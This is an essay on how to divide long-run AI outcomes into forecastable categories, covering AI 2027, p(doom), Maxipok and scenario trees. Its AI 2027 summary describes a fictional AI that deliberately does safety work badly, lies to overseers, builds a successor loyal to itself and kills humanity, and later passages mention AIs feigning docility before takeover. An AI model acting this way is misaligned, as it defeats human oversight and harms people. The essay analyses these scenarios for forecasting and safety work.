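# How to structure scenario forecasts of long-run AI outcomes beyond two endings

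## What a scenario forecast is and how two endings became common

A scenario forecast of artificial intelligence is a written account of how the technology might develop over years or decades, and how that would affect humanity. Researchers, companies and governments write such accounts because they have to make decisions about AI before anyone can see the results. Some scenarios follow a few years month by month, while others sketch the state of the world in 2100. Much of the best-known writing ends either with humanity dead or permanently sidelined, or with disease and poverty gone. The author often uses a single probability to split the likelihood between these two endings.

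### Scenario, forecast and outcome category

A *scenario* is a described course of events leading to a stated outcome, with or without a probability. For example, an AI company automates its own research in 2027 and loses control of the resulting AI, which kills everyone in 2030. A *forecast* is a statement of how likely a defined event is by a defined date, such as a 50% chance that AI outperforms human experts at nearly all office work by the end of 2030. It doesn't need to include how the event comes about. An *outcome category* is a defined class of end states at a stated date, such as "no humans are alive in 2100". That category includes both the scenario above and one in which terrorists use an obedient AI to design a plague that kills everyone.

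An outcome category such as extinction includes every route to that outcome, so it is at least as likely as any single route and usually much more likely. People who confuse the category with one story about it often mistakenly conclude that extinction is far-fetched because the story about 2030 seems far-fetched, or that extinction is likely because the story is gripping. Each detail a writer adds to a story makes it easier to picture but can only lower its probability.

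### Predicting, exploring and recommending

Authors also write scenarios for different reasons, and a reader who misses the reason will judge the scenario by the wrong standard. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to methods in futures studies, sorts scenarios by the question the user needs answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target.

The first question calls for prediction. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in April 2025 with the stated goal of "predictive accuracy". Events can prove such a scenario wrong, and the nonprofit invited people to check.

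An exploratory set of scenarios fails if it leaves its users unprepared for what happens. A good example of such a set comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that describes its AI scenarios as "not predictive". Its staff picked nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations of answers. Among them were whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree to binding limits on advanced models. The staff removed the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. They dropped the futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows because they thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because they thought such futures unlikely. Readers therefore can't infer how likely a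 grim future is from the number of grim scenarios in an exploratory set.

A scenario written to recommend a course of action can be improbable and still be useful, as long as its steps would work if people took them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that the group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a way to present its policy recommendations and assumes that the government follows them.

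Not everyone would accept this broad use of the word "scenario". *Scenario types and techniques* acknowledges that Herman Kahn, who did more than anyone to start the practice, would not have called a prediction a scenario.

### From nuclear war to oil to AI

Kahn was a young defense analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the late 1940s. According to strategy+business, he began telling brief stories about the many ways in which hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. There had been too few nuclear wars to calculate averages, so planners had to use stories for some of the purposes that statistics serve elsewhere. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the technique from those defense projects into corporate planning from the late 1960s on.

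The oil firm Royal Dutch/Shell, where the economist Pierre Wack ran the planning group, made scenario planning famous. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts work well as long as tomorrow resembles today, but fail at the large shifts, when managers need them most. In his first attempt at scenarios, in France, his team combined the possible answers to two questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalize the oil market. The four resulting scenarios led only to obvious, simplistic and conflicting strategies.

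It helped to separate events that were already on their way from those that were still open. Wack's example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later. Shell tried scenario planning experimentally in 1971 and recommended it to the whole group in 1973, the year of the oil crisis. Contrasting "AI goes well" with "AI goes badly" looks a lot like the French exercise, because it describes an obvious uncertainty but gives little help in deciding what to do.

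Wack wrote that the method had prepared Shell's management for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, treats the later stories of foresight as hyperbole and myth-making. It also records that the first scenarios went to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries. The success story that most people cite for scenario planning therefore comes largely from the man who ran it at Shell, and scenarios were used to persuade people almost from the start.

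Scenario forecasts of AI gained much of their present standing from one blog post, Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like". Published in 2021, it described a single timeline of the next five years, with no branches. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo anticipated chatbots, models that reason step by step in writing, American limits on chip exports to China, and training runs costing $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander listed the misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The export limits came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025, so both came earlier than Kokotajlo expected. The flood of AI propaganda he expected had not arrived. Alexander later helped write the sequel, so he is not a neutral judge, but the dates are easy to check.

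OpenAI hired him a year after the post, and he did not publish the promised continuation into 2027 while he worked there. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it.

### *AI 2027*: one story, one fork, two endings

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AIs become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. China steals one of the models and stays a few months behind. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training mostly rewarded success at tasks, and could reward honesty only where someone could check it. Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it holds back on research that might expose its misalignment.

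The safety team finds suggestive evidence that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing some safety work badly. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at that work. Someone leaks a memo about the findings. A committee of company and government representatives must now decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while the Chinese program is two months behind.

The committee votes 6–4 to slow down in one branch and 6–4 to carry on in the other, a difference of two members changing their votes.

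If the race continues, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and the successor charms the US government into trusting it. By the end of 2027 the successor has reached *superintelligence*, meaning it is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The American and Chinese systems then arrange a peace treaty that is secretly a bargain between the two AIs. In the AI Futures Project's account, by late 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and people who no longer work live on a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030, to free the remaining land for factories and solar panels, the AI releases biological weapons and kills everyone.

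In the slowdown ending, researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and go back to older models. They use these to build systems that reason in plain English, so that people can follow the systems' plans. The president gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of its American rivals, which leaves the company with half of the world's AI computing power. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and this time it does what the people who control it want. Poverty ends here too, and people set off to settle the solar system.

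The masters, however, are a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. A superintelligent surveillance system watches the public, a drone-assisted coup brings down the Chinese government, and a world government forms under obvious American control. The AI Futures Project ends this branch by asking whether the committee would hand its power back or use it to end democracy, and calls both plausible. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls the rule of such a group "technofeudalism". Rodriguez and Cox, on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarize the two endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Their summary is more accurate than "doom or utopia", though harsher than the scenario itself, which leaves the committee's choice open.

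The two branches also look very similar to the people living in them. Both describe the economy of 2028 in nearly the same words, including the detail that workers who lose their jobs are happy about it. In 2029, a citizen of either world would probably have said that AI had turned out well.

The AI Futures Project wrote its scenario forward, period by period, and the story ended in extinction. According to the foreword, the team also wanted a more hopeful ending, so it wrote one from the same premises. The two endings were therefore not the result of dividing up the possible futures. A note adds that the second was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. The team does not recommend that ending as a plan, and it calls the whole scenario one of many possible futures. Its role-playing exercises support this. The project's *About Us* page reports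 more than 30 of them, each starting from the story's April 2027. Sometimes governments fail to respond to events and cede power to the leading company, sometimes the AI follows human intentions and sometimes it does not, and a few games escalate to a third world war. The group also offered $2,500 for high-quality alternative scenarios.

The title misled many readers about when the authors expected AI of roughly human-level generality. At publication, their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035, all later than in the story, and they have since revised them. They set the story in 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year. This is consistent with their later medians. If the probability peaks early and then declines over decades, the most likely year comes well before the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

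### Two visions and one number

The two-sided debate predates *AI 2027*. More than a year earlier, the Berkman Klein Center (2024) publicized Ethan Zuckerman's argument that a struggle between AI "doomers" and "accelerationists" would decide how the technology evolves. By the autumn of 2026, complaints about this framing had become common. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes a debate that people often present as a choice between utopianism and apocalypse. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption diverts attention from data centers and AI weapons that already exist.

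Mudd gives the most careful description in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, an essay Prospect published in September 2026. Mudd sees two incompatible visions, a grand Silicon Valley utopia and a disaster that people cannot comprehend. The utopia is described in detail, with cured diseases, an end to work, uploaded minds and colonies on other planets. The disaster reaches the public as talk of probabilities and alignment failures, with no image like the mushroom cloud to help people picture it. Mudd draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that human beings can now produce far more than they can imagine. On this account, the two sides are hardly arguing about the same events. Some of the enthusiasts see the end of the present human order as the way to something greater, and think the real danger is moving too slowly.

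If there are only two possible futures, one number seems enough to record what a person believes. That number is nicknamed *p(doom)*, a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, and it is often stated without a definition or a date. The more exact term for what most people have in mind is *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to extinction, 30% to permanent rule by a small group, and 50% to everything else. Their p(doom) is 20% if doom means extinction, but 50% if it means existential catastrophe and they count permanent rule by a small group as one. Two people with the same forecast could therefore report different values of p(doom).

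For ordinary risks, a forecaster bases such a number on a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how often something like the event happens. Insurers, for example, price fire cover from past fires. For superintelligence, people disagree about which class to use. The New York Times editorial that prompted Mudd's essay cited the postwar control of nuclear weapons as grounds for optimism. Mudd saw in the same history how hard it is for a society to recognize a danger in the first place. The AI Futures Project compares its task to predicting a third world war, but with even less help from past cases.

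This suggests an order of work for writing or checking a fuller forecast. The first step is to divide the possible outcomes so that exactly one of them must come true, because a probability for an undefined outcome means nothing. The writer then describes each outcome in enough detail to judge whether it would last, and marks the places where the result depends on someone's decision, such as the committee's vote. Only then does the writer assign probabilities, or withhold them where the evidence is too thin. The remaining steps are to test the claims against surveys and past forecasting records, publish the forecast with its date, and revise it publicly.

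## Deciding whether two outcomes are enough

A forecast with two outcomes takes much less work than one with six. Each added outcome needs a definition, a probability and an account of how the world gets there, and that work is wasted if it never changes a decision. Many people who expect superintelligence think two outcomes are enough. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought describe a common view that outcomes are "effectively all-or-nothing" and depend on one challenge, AI alignment. They reject this view, but there are serious arguments for it.

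### Why the middle might not last

The best-known argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict where the world ends up but, as Adler points out in a review of the book, take no position on when superintelligence will arrive, what technique will produce it or what steps it would follow to kill people. They class those as "hard calls", because small accidents could change the answers. An "easy call" concerns the state a system settles into by almost any route. Their example, quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, is an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but everyone knows the cube will melt.

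Yudkowsky and Soares also compare superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that beats any human. Its opponent can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, they apply this to AIs that act in the real world, arguing that the smarter the AI, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal.

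Yudkowsky and Soares' argument that a superintelligence would get what it wants doesn't by itself rule out a middling future. They also have to show that an AI with partly humane goals wouldn't produce a partly good world, which they try to do in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. In one example, engineers give a superintelligence every human value except a liking for novelty, and it steers toward a single "best" day, repeated forever. In another, a superintelligence has picked up millions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for free people getting what they want, and spends a billionth of the universe's resources on that one. It would still have to interpret "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years,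 or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences would also interfere, just as humans who want to conserve nature might still remove the parasites. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these particular futures, but use them to argue that there are many ways to care about people slightly wrongly and that most of them end badly.

They also don't expect an AI to spare people just because doing so would take so few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 0.000000045% of the sunlight it could collect if it left a gap to light the Earth. He compares this to Bernard Arnault, who doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks, even though $77 is the same share of his $170 billion.

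*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* allows for exceptions to human extinction. In the story it presents as the most plausible known way for humans to live on after superintelligence, the AI keeps records of people who once lived and sells a copy to distant aliens, who run digital humans in a kind of zoo. The article classes this as an unhappy ending too.

An economic argument leads to a similar conclusion without a sudden attack. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue that firms will hand decisions to AI to cut costs, and that competition will force reluctant firms to follow. Human decision-making is orders of magnitude slower, so an economy that insists on it gives up a great deal of growth, and someone will eventually turn to AI to capture that growth. Growiec and Prettner expect the shift to be irreversible, because AI abilities would keep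 growing faster than human ones. They also expect one AI to dominate the rest, since software can run as perfect copies on all available hardware.

Both arguments support the claim that the world will settle into some lasting state, but they give much less support to the claim that there are only two such states, or that these lie at the extremes. Ice in hot water has one end state, but a world under a permanent ruler could have as many end states as there are possible rulers. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a dictator whose regime never falls. That society could be anything from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wants. Growiec and Prettner's own scenarios after an AI takeover include abundance under a benevolent AI, immediate extinction, and extinction at some later date.

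Two posts on the forum LessWrong disagree about the case in between, where AIs care about people a little. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* guesses that even if superintelligence turns out somewhat nice, most biological humans die 10 to 80 years later unless people first build extremely robust safeguards. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* replies that humans probably wouldn't let an existing civilization of octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources. AIs trained on human writing might feel the same about humans, and if they also kept their own values from drifting, people could survive indefinitely with little control over anything. The posts disagree about how long a half-good arrangement can last, which the chess comparison doesn't settle.

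In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts a significant chance of extinction but gives two reasons to doubt that it is almost certain. Superintelligent AIs might be humanity's worthy descendants, in which case a future without biological humans could be a good outcome. People might also design superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral. The chess engine Stockfish always plays to win, so its opponent knows where it is heading, but the analogy applies less obviously to a system built to hold back and leave decisions to others. But Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's willingness to accept correction works against its ability to steer, and will be difficult to preserve as the AI becomes more capable.

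### Bostrom's rule and the assumption behind it

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that even if people never leave the Earth, an existential catastrophe would mean losing at least 10 million billion future lives. Lowering its probability by a millionth of one percentage point would therefore be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. Because the stakes are so large, he proposed a rule of thumb, *Maxipok*, for anyone acting for the good of all: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

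Bostrom counts a global totalitarian regime that never ends as an existential catastrophe. Some futures that look intermediate are therefore catastrophes by his definition, and the objection that Maxipok ignores dictatorship is a poor one.

A better objection is that high stakes also raise the value of smaller improvements. If the future is worth 10 million billion lives, making it 5% better is worth 500 trillion lives. MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making all of future civilization 5% less valuable. If survival without that government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Under Maxipok, we should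 still accept it. A 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, so Bostrom can't avoid this result by widening the bad category.

MacAskill and Assadi quote Bostrom's view that existential risk is most useful as a concept when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful when there is a wide range of about equally plausible futures in between. Bostrom leaned toward the sharp split because many sufficiently good civilizations might, over time, approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi call the two-cluster assumption *Dichotomy*, adding the condition that no available action can move the future out of the two clusters. They examine three reasons to believe Dichotomy.

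One reason two outcomes might be enough is convergence. Bostrom suggested that a decent society might keep improving until it is close to ideal. In an economic version of this argument, people get less and less out of spending on themselves, so once they are rich enough, even a faint wish to do good could direct nearly all their further spending. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants have no such limit, like a collector's wish for ever more of the same thing, and that moral spending can go to mistaken causes, such as a future civilization using its galaxies to build temples. A dictator could also learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments.

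Another possible reason is that there's a ceiling on how good the future can be, and most surviving civilizations come close to it. Few people would give up a future with a hundred billion happy, free people on a healthy Earth for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that this future is already near the ceiling. But badness doesn't seem to have a matching floor, since ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so someone who accepts the ceiling but not the floor would see human survival as bad on balance if they gave even a tiny probability to a cosmos full of suffering, and would therefore have little reason to accept Maxipok.

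The third reason, nearly the opposite of the ceiling, is that the best use of resources might be so much better than any other likely use that everything short of it is worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence is thin and mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light or sound grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests a narrower range. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim, and argue that even if true it wouldn't be enough to support Dichotomy, because different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If a tenth of the resources go to the best use, the future gets about a tenth of its possible value, and that share could be anything from none to all.

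Their most general argument is that someone split evenly between thinking that futures fall into two clusters and thinking that they vary continuously should average the two views, and so give substantial weight to intermediate outcomes. They admit that this is too quick, because the two-cluster view could dominate the average if much more were at stake in it. They resist weighting views by their stakes because doing so has no natural stopping point, and would give still more weight to views on which the best futures are ten billion times better than the rest. I find it hard to see how a forecaster could settle such questions, but an honest forecast doesn't require settling them.

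### What survival leaves open

*Long-term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum et al., 2019) describes four types of future instead of two: civilization might stay broadly as it is, suffer a catastrophe, change fundamentally through new technology, or spread into space. Baum and colleagues agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future. But they treat catastrophe as the start of several possible histories, since survivors might rebuild. A defender of two outcomes can fairly answer that any of the four types might still end up either very good or very bad. The four types show that survival can take several forms, but they don't show that those forms differ much in value.

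Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers how good the future would be if humanity survives. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If we take 80% and 10% as the estimates, the expected value is 8 on a scale from 0 (humanity doesn't survive) to 100 (the best feasible future). Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10, as would improving the average surviving future from 10 to 12.5.

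MacAskill concedes that improving surviving futures is probably less tractable than preventing catastrophe. Even if there is far more to gain from improving them, there may be no good way to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares would also reject the 80% figure, and much of the disagreement is about that number.

### The practical case for one question

Even a forecaster who agrees with Forethought might stick to two outcomes because they are easier to use. It will be clear in 2100 whether humans are extinct, but people would have to agree on what a good life is and whose lives count before they could judge whether humanity is flourishing.

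Naming a single outcome to avoid also makes the request clear. MIRI's *The Problem* calls extinction the default outcome unless governments halt development. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* presents this as a bet that the public will respond better to a claim without ambivalence. Yudkowsky and Soares see no downside to this simplicity. They write in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that backing off from superintelligence is the best option both for people alive today and for the long-term future. If so, measuring the long-term future separately wouldn't change the decision.

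Two outcomes are enough for the choice between building superintelligence and not building it. A government that has already decided to build it faces other choices, such as who controls the system. A forecast that records only whether humanity survives would leave out the main drawback of the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which is rule by a small committee.

A single number can also make people seem to agree about policy more than they do. *Varieties of Doom* gives the example of someone in 1900 who sees a 20% chance of doom from the greenhouse effect. It doesn't follow that governments should have banned industrial machinery, or even private ownership of it. The right response depends on what the harm is, how quickly it arrives and what people could do in the meantime.

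### The test for merging outcomes

Whether two outcomes are enough depends on the options someone is choosing between. For each option, let P(c) be the probability of catastrophe. The expected value is then:

P(c) × average value given catastrophe + (1 − P(c)) × average value given no catastrophe

If neither average changes from option to option, and catastrophe has the lower one, the option with the lowest P(c) is always best, so merging the outcomes into two does no harm. If an option changes either average, ranking by P(c) alone can put the options in the wrong order.

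Take three policies, with catastrophe meaning extinction. The values are invented for illustration.

| | Extinction (value 0) | Entrenched oligarchy (value 20) | Flourishing (value 100) | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy A | 10% | 30% | 60% | 66 |
| Policy B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 42 |
| Policy C | 4% | 32% | 64% | 70.4 |

A and B both carry a 10% risk of extinction, but A is worth 66 and B only 42, because the average value of survival is about 73 under A and 47 under B. A two-outcome forecast leaves out this difference, so it can't help choose between them even if its extinction estimate is perfectly accurate.

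Merging flourishing and oligarchy into a single survival outcome does no harm when comparing policies A and C. Policy C might be better security against the theft of a model that can design pathogens. It makes extinction less likely but doesn't affect who holds power, so flourishing remains twice as likely as oligarchy if humanity survives. The average value of survival is about 73 under both policies, so comparing their extinction risks is enough to correctly identify C as the better one.

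MacAskill and Assadi divide the difference in value between two options into two parts. One comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and the other from changing the value of the future if catastrophe is avoided. For the world government, the first part is a gain of 1 and the second a loss of 5, for a net loss of 4. Between A and B, the first part is zero, so the second accounts for the entire gap of 24.

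One way to keep two outcomes is to count permanent oligarchy as an existential catastrophe. A's risk is then 40% and B's is 70%, so the forecast ranks A above B. This is a good fix, and often the simplest, but it fails when options trade one bad outcome for another. Suppose a fourth policy gives a 38% chance of extinction and a 62% chance of flourishing. Its risk of catastrophe is lower than A's, but its expected value is 62, against A's 66. The forecast treats extinction and oligarchy as equally bad, although the person using it values extinction at 0 and oligarchy at 20.

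The result also depends on those values. Someone who values a rich, peaceful oligarchy at 90 would put A at 87 and B at 84, and would lose little by merging oligarchy with flourishing. Someone who values it at 1 would lose almost nothing by merging it with extinction. The philosophical defenses of Dichotomy likewise push intermediate futures toward one end of the scale. Catastrophes can also differ in value. If a policy kept A's probabilities but replaced extinction with lasting mass suffering, valued at −100, the expected value would drop from 66 to 56 with no change in P(c).

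Small differences in the averages matter most when the risk of catastrophe is low. Halving a 10% risk raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95%. If catastrophe is valued at zero, a fall of just over 5% in the average value of survival cancels that gain. Halving a 90% risk raises the chance of survival from 10% to 55%, and the average value of survival would have to fall by about 80% to cancel the gain. People who think doom is nearly certain therefore have good reason to focus on survival, but someone who shares MacAskill's estimate needs to know what kind of survival each policy makes more likely.

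## Dividing the possible outcomes into categories

The policies compared above could end in extinction, entrenched oligarchy or flourishing. Those three outcomes were enough for the arithmetic, but many futures fit none of them. AI systems might run the world and keep people comfortable, or people in 2100 might still be arguing about AI much as they do now. A forecaster who divides 100% among the three outcomes either gives such futures no probability or mislabels them.

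A usable forecast needs a *partition*, a set of outcome categories of which exactly one must turn out true. A set fails if some possible future fits no category or fits more than one. Many published sets of AI futures have both problems, usually because they were written to start a discussion rather than to have probabilities assigned to them.

### How to draw the lines

The first step is to fix a date for judging the outcomes. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people are rich and at peace in 2029 but dead by the end of 2030, so the scenario's category depends on the date chosen. A later date leaves time for slow consequences to appear but makes the forecast harder.

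The next step is to choose the variables. A variable is worth including if some option under consideration could change it, the change would matter, and the variable is distinct from the others. In its 2023 AI scenarios, Britain's Government Office for Science treated the effect on jobs as part of how widely people use AI. The new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), separates the two because firms can use AI everywhere and still keep their workers.

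The right list of variables depends on who will use it. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 candidates and kept nine, dropping those it saw mainly as causes or consequences of the rest. For example, it dropped a rise in American unemployment of at least five percentage points, reasoning that job losses depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Leaving this variable out keeps the set small, but a labor ministry would want to include it.

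Each variable needs a threshold that an outsider could check. People can disagree about whether "powerful AI is freely available", so the centre specifies that anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. It defines large-scale misuse as misuse that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a shift of more than 3% in an election result.

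Even careful forecasters sometimes define a category inconsistently. The centre's table defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but the centre's explanation of which combinations it discarded defines the same variable as a lead of at least one year. A future with an eight-month lead would count as narrow under the first definition but not the second.

Once the thresholds are written down, the forecaster checks for overlaps and gaps by trying to invent a world that fits two categories and another that fits none. Yes-or-no questions make this easier, as long as "no" means "not yes". If "no" means "the opposite", intermediate outcomes have no category. Categories based on stories rather than questions usually need a residual category for everything else. If the residual category gets 30% of the probability, the forecaster has probably missed an outcome that should have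 its own category.

The last step is to test the scheme on futures that are hard to classify, preferably ones that other people thought up, because whoever designs a scheme tends to think of futures that fit it.

### Question trees

In a question tree, each answer leads either to another question or to an outcome. This avoids questions that don't apply, such as how many superintelligences there are in a world that never builds one. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, is a well-known small example. In effect, they ask whether AI progress fizzles out and, if not, whether civilization recognizably continues and whether the result is good or bad.

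If AI progress fizzles, we get "AI-Fizzle", in which AI disappoints people roughly as nuclear power did. If progress continues and civilization stays recognizable, the outcome is either "Futurama", where AI is a tool that mostly helps, or "AI-Dystopia", where similar technology brings mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite. If civilization becomes unrecognizable, the outcome is either "Singularia", where AIs act like benevolent gods, or "Paperclipalypse", where they wipe people out.

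Aaronson and Barak borrowed the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that theoretical computer scientists might live in. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures that exclude one another, but Aaronson and Barak warn that theirs are extreme cases, that the real future could be a mixture of them, and that humanity could move from one to another. They add that some people might call the same future Futurama and others AI-Dystopia.

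That last overlap arises because the question of whether the result is "good or bad" has no threshold. In the comments, the physicist John Preskill asked where to find the world in which we all become cyborgs. Aaronson replied that it probably wasn't a separate world. People could file it under Singularia if they thought cyborg life would be heavenly, AI-Dystopia if they thought it would be hellish, and Futurama otherwise. Another commenter, Isaac Grosof, wanted to separate Singularia from Paperclipalypse by whether anyone, human or not, has a joyful life. Two people could therefore agree on every physical fact about the world in 2100 but put it in different categories, so their probabilities would not be comparable.

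Timing is also a problem. Aaronson and Barak suggest that the AIs of Paperclipalypse might pretend to be docile tools until conditions are right. Until then, everyone would report that they were living in Futurama.

*Possible Futures* (Borretti, November 2026) draws a larger tree, with six questions and ten endings. The main question is whether AI becomes massively better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. If it doesn't, lesser AI may still automate nearly every job ("Permanent Underclass") or continue to complement human workers ("Enduring Complementarity"). If it does, the next question is whether people can instill their values in it. If they can't, the result is "Classic Doom" or, if the AIs leave people alone, a coexistence called "Orion's Arm". If they can, an AI that follows an impersonal system of values becomes "The Singleton", a single mind that rules everyone. AIs that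 instead do what their operators intend lead to a world state if there is one such AI, a concentration of power if there are a few, or a "MAD World" if there are many.

The remaining two endings, "Misuse Doom" and an international halt that Borretti calls "Butlerian Jihad", branch off before the main question. As a result, Misuse Doom overlaps with the world state, since Borretti says its AI might faithfully obey its operator, and the world state begins the same way. The halt may not be an ending, because Borretti writes that if it fails, we go back to the start.

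Humans can also die out on at least three branches. Misuse Doom and Classic Doom are the obvious ones. The third is The Singleton, whose creators might give it values that rank a mass of insects above a person of the same weight. Someone who wants the total probability of extinction has to add up the risk from all three, and could easily count only Classic Doom. Borretti's tree sorts futures mainly by how they come about. That suits an official deciding whether to spend money on biosecurity or alignment research, but it is a poor fit for anyone who mainly wants to know whether humans will survive.

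A tree can also miss futures because of the order of its questions. Borretti asks how many superintelligences there are only after establishing that they obey their operators, so the tree has no category for a world with several superintelligences that each follow a different impersonal system of values.

### Two crossed axes

The second method is to pick two variables, give each two values, and describe the four combinations. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents its scenarios this way. One variable is whether automated AI research drives rapid progress toward general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and yields narrower applications. The other is whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI.

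Two such axes make four boxes, but the centre has five scenarios, each with two endings. Its "Plateau" scenario shows why four boxes were too few. In both endings, a fictional company called FrontierAI takes a risk on one last enormous training run after years of slowing progress. In "A bright winter", the run disappoints, AI stocks crash, and by 2029 people use cheap, widely available AI as just another tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival then releases a comparable model that anyone can download, hackers remove its safeguards, and ransomware cripples retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

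Both endings share a scenario in which progress is gradual and development is spread out. The pleasant ending differs from the grim one mostly in whether safeguards against misuse hold, which neither axis shows. The centre built the scenarios from its nine variables and used the two axes only to present them. A forecaster who copies the chart and skips the nine variables would lose the distinction that policymakers most need.

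Crossed axes are good at showing how two variables interact, which someone studying each variable separately would miss. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, crosses the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of roughly human-level generality, with the difficulty of making it safe. Each variable has three values, which gives nine boxes. Which timeline is better can depend on the difficulty. Having 20 years until AGI leaves more time to prepare than having five, but if safety turns out to be easy, five might be better because the benefits arrive sooner.

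When a chart's axes are labeled only at their extremes, the outcomes in between have no category, even though they may hold much of the probability. "Fast" and "gradual" cover every outcome without overlap only once someone specifies the cutoff between them. Even then, the chart presents every combination as possible, although some may make no sense.

### Combining many variables and pruning

In *morphological analysis*, the forecaster lists the possible values of every variable, forms every combination, and strikes out those that can't or probably won't occur. The number of combinations grows very fast with the number of variables. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 variables and 47 values between them, which make 15,116,544 combinations.

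Nobody can read 15 million scenarios, so analysts instead check whether small groups of values can occur together. Forty-seven values make at most 1,081 pairs, which a team could get through in a few days. Each impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it. For example, nine yes-or-no variables give 512 combinations, and one impossible pair removes a quarter of them, or 128.

Removing so many futures at once is also risky. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an escalating US–China rivalry over AI in worlds where AI can't yet greatly speed up AI research. It reasoned that governments would be unlikely to make AI a top security priority without such rapid gains. This is a judgment about politics, and the combination is still logically possible. Two governments could race because they expect the breakthrough, or because each fears that the other expects it. On the centre's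 definitions, that judgment alone removes 128 futures, and a reader of the finished scenarios wouldn't know they had been candidates.

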